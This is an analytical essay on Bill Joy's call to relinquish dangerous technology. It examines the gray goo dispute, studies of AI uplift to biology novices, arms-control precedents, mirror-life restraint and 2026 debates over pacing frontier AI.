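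Brown and Duguid's claims about machine learning and language are now out of date. They thought that robots' intelligence was "profoundly hampered by their inability to learn in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. They would regard artificial life as a metaphor rather than a threat until it could, among other things, enter a debate or take a class. Chatbots now debate fluently, and they gained their abilities by learning from examples. Brown and Duguid's view of physical robots has held up better, since robots in 2026 still cannot build copies of themselves from raw materials.

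### Gray goo and the assembler dispute

Joy expected the breakthrough to assemblers within twenty years. Drexler and Richard Smalley argued bitterly over whether anyone could build one. Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, worried that talk of dangers, including Joy's essay, would lose nanotechnology its public support. Baum (2003) introduces their letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

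Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right positions, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, much as they do in enzymes and ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins.

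Smalley replied that assemblers that work like enzymes would need water and could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", while assemblers that work without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody has. Drexler chose the version without water and described factories in which conveyors and positioning devices would carry out the reactions. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He thought very few reactions would work reliably.

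Smalley did not show that every dry assembler is impossible, and Drexler had calculations but no working machine. Smalley's dilemma still damages Joy's argument. Living cells prove that wet replicators are possible, but a wet replicator is a kind of germ, with a germ's weaknesses, and belongs under genetics. Gray goo is a separate danger only if it is tougher than life, and that would require dry chemistry, which nobody has demonstrated.

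Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, assumed that the chemistry worked and asked how fast gray goo could spread. If doubling time were the only limit, machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds could consume the biosphere in about two hours. They would need about a month to cross the globe if the wind carried them from a single place. Shortages of elements such as sulphur might also slow them. Heat is the tightest limit in his analysis, because taking living matter apart and rebuilding it releases so much energy. Machines slow enough to raise global temperatures by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, and the heat from faster machines would make them detectable sooner.

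He concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect every case he examined early enough for a defence. This is too optimistic, because an attacker who released the machines in many places at once could accept being noticed and still leave the defenders very little time. He argues more convincingly that a machine able to digest every kind of living thing is highly unlikely to arise by accident, because it would need such careful design.

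Drexler reached a similar view by different reasoning. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he explained that factories that do not replicate are a simpler and more efficient way to make things with atomic precision, so nobody has a reason to do the hard engineering a runaway replicator would require. He pictured a machine with a fan and small rubber feet, no more mobile than a desktop printer. He called gray goo an "obsolete distraction" and wished he had picked a less catchy name.

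Drexler had changed his mind about what engineers would want to build, but he still held that runaway replication breaks no physical law, so this was not the retraction it is sometimes called. His revised view rules out Joy's simple accident but not a malicious builder, though such a person would have to do the difficult work without the commercial investment that Joy expected to produce assemblers.

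By late 2026 nobody had built a self-copying assembler. Chemists have made molecules with moving parts, and biochemists use AI to design proteins that do not exist in nature. Most of this work uses chemistry in liquids, the only kind Smalley thought was available.

### How far knowledge goes

Organisms already replicate themselves, so the case for KMD in biology depends on whether knowledge alone is enough to cause mass destruction. People who doubt that it is usually cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, trained scientists and several years to work. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, but its attempts at biological weapons killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. When members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, they used a harmless vaccine strain.

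Scholars often attribute such failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and cannot easily get from a text. But Aum used the wrong strain because it failed to obtain or recognise the right one, not because its members lacked manual skill. The FBI concluded that one man sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. This supports Joy's concern about individuals, but the man it identified was an experienced scientist at an army laboratory, so the case does not support Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough.

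AI has made the question more urgent, because a chatbot can answer a beginner's questions in a way that a textbook cannot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory, in which 77 novices had access to AI models and 76 had only the Internet. The researchers asked both groups to carry out the core tasks involved in producing a virus from genetic material. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed them, against five without it (6.6 per cent).

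So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among those who stayed to the end, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 63 per cent of the control group, a statistically significant difference. The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence that it gave them no help.

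The chatbots' mistakes may explain part of the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, but only another trial could measure how much that would help novices in the lab.

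On computer-based tasks the effect is already large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the Internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers logged every use of the models to stop the control group from cheating, and the staff who ran the sessions could not see most of the answers. In one long virology task, everyone received the key scientific paper, which probably made the advantage of AI look smaller than it was. The two experiments suggest that AI supplies knowledge much more readily than skill, a distinction Joy overlooks when he writes of "knowledge alone".

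How much protection the gap gives is disputed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that security experts rely too heavily on beginners' inexperience. This is an informed opinion, based on some 60 years of combined laboratory work by them and their colleagues. The low success rates in the trial count somewhat against it, but people can learn basic skills, and a determined attacker would have more time than a study volunteer.

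Automation could also make the skill unnecessary. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and intervened when equipment failed, and that it worked only with DNA and similar molecules, not with living cells. The published work does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with it. But whoever makes the request no longer has to supply the expertise, so the operators of such a laboratory would have to recognise and refuse dangerous requests.

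## Relinquishment, verification and the scientists' oath

Joy reaches his remedy by ruling out the alternatives. One is to leave Earth. Some "serious people", Joy writes, already want to colonise the galaxy with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that travel from star to star and copy themselves on the way. He asks who would answer for the people left behind, and he expects the emigrants to take their problems with them. (He does not remark that the probes would themselves be self-replicating machines.)

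Joy also considers whether shields could protect against dangerous technologies. Drexler had proposed a shield against runaway assemblers that would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objects that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body it protects. He sees "similar difficulties" with shields against robots and engineered diseases. He therefore considers relinquishment, the limiting of dangerous knowledge, the only realistic alternative.

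This kind of argument works only if the list of options is complete, and Joy's list isn't. He omits rules that let research continue under containment, controls on equipment and materials, and a policy of developing defences before the dangerous applications. His objections to shields apply mostly to Drexler's. Vaccines and disease surveillance are also shields, and they don't tend to attack the biosphere.

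Joy also holds shields to a higher standard than relinquishment. He quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who ridiculed missile defences that would "only" let through a few per cent of the missiles. But if one person can cause unlimited destruction, a ban that a few per cent of laboratories evade has the same flaw. Shields and bans can each reduce the danger, and governments could use both.

Joy never specifies which knowledge he would give up. He writes of "certain" technologies, and he thinks golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, is probably a good thing. His critics described the proposal more broadly than he did. Kurzweil described it as halting progress in whole fields such as nanotechnology, and More as giving up all three technologies "and all associated fields". Joy invited these readings by treating GNR as a single danger and drawing no boundary within it.

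### The atomic bomb and biological weapons

Joy uses the history of the atomic bomb to warn about momentum. Soon after Germany surrendered, some physicists suggested to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos, that perhaps they should stop. Oppenheimer answered that the United Nations, which was about to be founded, ought to know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy finds this reason strange and suspects that the work continued because the first test was so close. The physicists went ahead even though a calculation had given a three-in-a-million chance that they would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the world.

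Joy thinks governments missed a chance to avoid the arms race after the war. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, to which Oppenheimer contributed, proposed that nations hand over their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United States submitted a version of this, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, but it was never adopted. Joy quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who blames the sanctions that Bernard Baruch had insisted on adding. But Rhodes also thinks Stalin would almost certainly have rejected the plan anyway. If Rhodes is right, governments had little chance of avoiding the arms race this way, but Joy mentions the point only in brackets and doesn't discuss it.

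Joy's example of successful relinquishment is biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally after realising that they took enormous effort to create but that others could then easily copy them. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the politics in The New York Review of Books in 2003. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who opposed the American programme, was a neighbour and friend of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson convinced Kissinger, who convinced Nixon, that the weapons were more dangerous to the United States than to any enemy. It was hard to imagine wanting to use them, and terrorists could plausibly get hold of some. In 1969 Nixon announced that he was dismantling the programme. Britain soon did the same, and in 1972 both countries and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which permanently banned the weapons.

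Joy calls this a "shining example of relinquishment" but doesn't mention that the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, developing and stockpiling new weapons until the country collapsed in 1991. Joy could have known this, because Boris Yeltsin had admitted to the programme in 1992 and Ken Alibek, one of its former managers, had published a book about it in 1999. Dyson still thought the world far better off with the convention, because without it nobody would have legal grounds to act against a weapons programme. That is a good reason to keep the treaty, but Joy's proposal requires a ban that people obey.

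The precedent is also narrower than Joy's proposal. Nixon gave up biological weapons he had no use for, and he kept his nuclear ones. Microbiology and research on defences continued, so he did not give up knowledge. A company that abandoned a profitable line of research would be making a much larger sacrifice.

### Inspection and privacy

Joy wants relinquishment to be verified rather than taken on trust. He writes that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes more difficult to distinguish from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons were a fairly easy case because military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and radioactivity is easy to measure. GNR technologies are harder because a laboratory that makes vaccines may look much like one that makes diseases. Joy therefore calls for a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons", but on an "unprecedented scale".

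No such verification regime existed, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In 2000 its members were negotiating a protocol that would have created an inspectorate, but the United States rejected the draft the following year, partly to protect commercial secrets. The members set up a working group in 2022 to return to the subject, but had not agreed on a system by the end of 2025. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Joy also cites, would have been a better model, because its inspectors visit commercial plants. But those inspectors have lists of chemicals to check, and nobody has drawn up a comparable list of dangerous knowledge.

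Relinquishment would be voluntary for the governments that agreed to it, but a scientist who disagreed would still have to admit inspectors. Joy writes of "enforcing" relinquishment, online as well as at physical sites, and expects strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action. He suggests new protection for companies' intellectual property in return for openness, but offers individuals nothing similar.

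By 2003 Joy seemed to want less compulsion. He told Reiss that he was not asking the government to do the job, and that centralised strategies such as Total Information Awareness, an American surveillance programme, don't work. He also feared that a government protecting people from terrorists could create a police state, so people might have to give up some powerful technology to keep their civil liberties. This is a better argument for relinquishment than any in the essay's discussion of privacy. However, the inspections he proposed in 2000 would take away some of the liberty he wanted to save.

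### The oath

Joy treats the oath as part of verification. He wants scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when necessary, "even at high personal cost". He says this would answer a call made fifty years after Hiroshima by Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate and one of the most senior surviving members of the Manhattan Project. Bethe had urged all scientists to "cease and desist" from work on nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction.

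Bethe's request was easier to follow than Joy's. A physicist who improves a warhead knows what it is for, but a biologist who studies how a virus spreads may be helping to prevent an epidemic or to start one. Refusing to take part may also achieve little. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the project continued without him. A whistleblower can do more, because exposing a secret project may stop it altogether.

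Soon after the essay appeared, Joy published an article in The Washington Post in which the oath became a vow, the first of five steps that Dyson later quoted:

1. Scientists, technologists and corporate leaders vow to avoid work on actual and potential weapons of mass destruction.
2. An international body publicly examines the dangers and ethical issues of new technology.
3. Stricter liability makes companies responsible for the consequences of their work, through insurance.
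4. International control covers knowledge and technologies that have great potential but are too dangerous to sell.
5. People relinquish knowledge and technologies so dangerous that it is better for nobody ever to have them.

The list is more practical than the essay, and it undermines the essay's argument, which arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Relinquishment now comes last, only for the worst cases, after three measures that Joy had not considered when he called it the only realistic alternative. The third measure also conflicts with one of his notes, in which he quotes David Forrest, a writer on nanotechnology regulation. Forrest observed that no developer could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should develop nanotechnology at all. No insurer could bear that cost either, though liability could still make companies more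 careful about smaller accidents.

Joy told Reiss that he wished the article had received more attention. He still thought an oath would be useful and wanted scientific communities to "police themselves", with international organisations promoting ethical behaviour. He answered "Catastrophe" when Reiss asked what would make scientists accept being told what to do.

### Narrow bans and broad ones

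In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) shared Joy's fears and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. He disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, arguing that nobody could abandon nanotechnology as a field because it was the result of miniaturisation throughout industry. He quoted Kaczynski, who had written that people cannot keep the good parts of technology, such as modern medicine, and discard the bad.

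Kurzweil proposed fine-grained relinquishment, which would ban only specific designs. The Foresight Institute, founded by Drexler, had proposed that nanotechnologists give up building things that can replicate in a natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had designed a "broadcast architecture" in which replicators would have to get their instructions from a secure central server, so an escaped machine could not keep copying itself.

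These rules suit machines that engineers design from scratch. Kurzweil admits that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own instructions, so his remedy is weakest against the danger he expected first. He and Joy disagreed less than their articles suggest. Joy's fifth step could be as narrow as Kurzweil's bans, and Kurzweil's plan includes regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, so it would reduce people's privacy somewhat too.

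Kurzweil's main objection to broad bans is that they would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. Some people would certainly carry on in secret, but they would lack open recruitment, published results and ordinary suppliers, so he is wrong to claim that their work would continue "unimpeded". Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons despite its money and trained scientists. The Soviet programme grew large in secret because a state ran it, so the objection is most serious where governments cheat.

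Kurzweil's test case for defences is the computer virus, which replicates itself and which people had feared would destroy computer networks. He estimates that antivirus defences kept the damage below a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers. He anticipates the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone, and replies that this is why more people release them and why the authorities respond less vigorously than they would to something lethal.

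The comparison is still too optimistic. A computer's owner can restore it from a backup, and a software company can release a fix in hours, whereas a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Low average damage is also weak evidence about the worst case, which was Joy's concern.

### Judging in advance

Michael Dertouzos, director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that anyone could choose what to relinquish. In excerpts in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. He argued that if people can't judge an invention after more than fifty years, they can hardly judge one in advance. He wanted to wait and see whether the dangers had any basis beyond "our imagination".

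Kurzweil and Dertouzos then argued the point in Technology Review, in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Kurzweil replied that we can see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make new pathogens without foreseeing every use of biotechnology. This is the right answer to Dertouzos. It is much easier to decide that cars need brakes than to decide whether cars are good overall. Waiting for evidence is also a poor policy for something that could copy itself before anyone had learned from the evidence.

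Dertouzos also argued that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology follows the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant. Even if that ratio holds, each evil person may become able to do more damage, which was Joy's point. In the end Dertouzos accepted guidelines, regulation and surveillance as partial remedies, all of which require someone to judge which dangers are serious.

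Dyson's objection was about freedom. In January 2001 he debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos. By his account, Joy was taking an extreme position in favour of precaution, and the organisers asked Dyson to take an extreme libertarian one to make the debate interesting. Dyson accused Joy of ignoring biologists' record of regulating themselves. When they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, Maxine Singer, Paul Berg and other leading biologists called for a moratorium until they could assess the dangers. Dyson says experiments stopped worldwide for ten months while scientists worked out guidelines, which forbade the most dangerous experiments and required containment for others. He knew of no serious health hazard from the work in the following twenty-five years. (He dates the discovery of the technique to 1975, but the call for a moratorium came in 1974.)

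Dyson then cited John Milton, who argued in 1644 against licensing books before publication. Milton accepted that books could be dangerous and wanted to punish them "thereafter", once they had done harm. Dyson proposed replacing "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument. He pointed out that religious wars were killing people across Europe at the time, so Parliament had good reason to regard some books as lethal.

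The wars left survivors to learn from them and punish the culprits, but punishment "thereafter" is no use against an experiment that could kill everyone. Dyson's own example also contradicts Milton's principle, because the biologists stopped their experiments before anyone was harmed. Dyson's two arguments are consistent only if he opposed restraint imposed by governments but was content for scientists to restrain themselves. By 2003 Joy was saying much the same.

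### Who would comply

Max More thought the chance of global relinquishment was practically zero, since even nuclear weapons had spread, though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. In his Extropy Institute reply he argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because responsible people would disarm and leave the power to "those full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to speed up their research so they could defend themselves.

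This is a good argument for keeping defensive research, but it doesn't apply to every weapon. Nixon gave up American germ weapons unilaterally because they gave no protection against anyone else's. A country would endanger itself by giving up vaccine research, but it would lose very little by refusing to create new plagues.

More's other argument is that delay would kill people. If the technologies would save 5 million lives a year and relinquishment postponed them by ten years, 50 million people would die. In a world of six billion people, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average, without counting future generations. On these invented figures, relinquishment would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. More thought it would increase the risk, so in his view the deaths would achieve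 nothing. He added that mere survival was "ethically and spiritually inadequate" and that he might reject relinquishment even if it worked, though few of the sick people for whom he was speaking would agree.

John McGinnis, a law professor, applied the problem of compliance to artificial intelligence in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He thought prohibitions were certain to fail under existing technology and geopolitics, because AI has both civilian and military uses and developers can easily hide their work. He expected little of Joy's oath because governments might pressure scientists, profits might tempt them, and they might not know which research would prove harmful or might disagree with Joy. McGinnis preferred to advance friendly AI faster than other kinds.

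Hiding the work has since become harder in one respect, because developers train the most capable models in large data centres full of specialised chips. But the same data centres serve ordinary customers, so Joy's difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work remains. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the AI company Anthropic suggested in 2026 a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties. The company said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine.

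### Mirror bacteria and a delayed model

Since 2024 biologists have been attempting something close to Joy's fifth step. Many molecules exist in mirror-image left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each of its main components. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists raised the alarm about such organisms.

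*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) warns that antibodies would not work against a mirror bacterium, antibiotics might not either, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might fail to detect it. It could then spread through people, crops and wildlife. A mirror bacterium is the nearest thing in real science to gray goo, and it would not need the dry chemistry that Smalley doubted.

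As far as anyone knows, no research group is now trying to make mirror life, though the European Union, the United States and China have funded projects, some as recently as 2019. Scientists have given up little so far by holding back, because experts think mirror life is still 10 to 30 years away. Biologists can also go on making mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because they last longer in the body.

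Deciding where research should stop is difficult. Scientists have already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, others are trying to assemble ordinary cells from scratch, and someone might combine the two. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and let a wider range of people attempt it. Banning only complete mirror cells would leave researchers free to develop nearly all the parts, but banning the parts could deprive patients of new medicines. The agreement has not yet had to restrain anyone able to build a mirror cell.

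On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, although it could have started at once. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it behaves as its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

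Even so, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Joy made a similar promise in 2000, writing that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work if he came to believe that more reliable software made the world more dangerous. Such promises depend on the judgement of people with a stake in continuing. Karpf (2026) had already raised this problem in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to an earlier essay by Amodei. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei does propose legislation, and Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.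 These evaluators could notice things that Joy's inspectors would miss, without risking their careers as his whistleblowers would.

The delay itself probably achieved little, since research and development continued while pretraining was stopped. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

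Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. The group's model suggests that if Anthropic kept to this rule the whole time AI was taking over that research, the median delay would be about two weeks for full automation of AI research and about four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects such a slowdown to require an international agreement.
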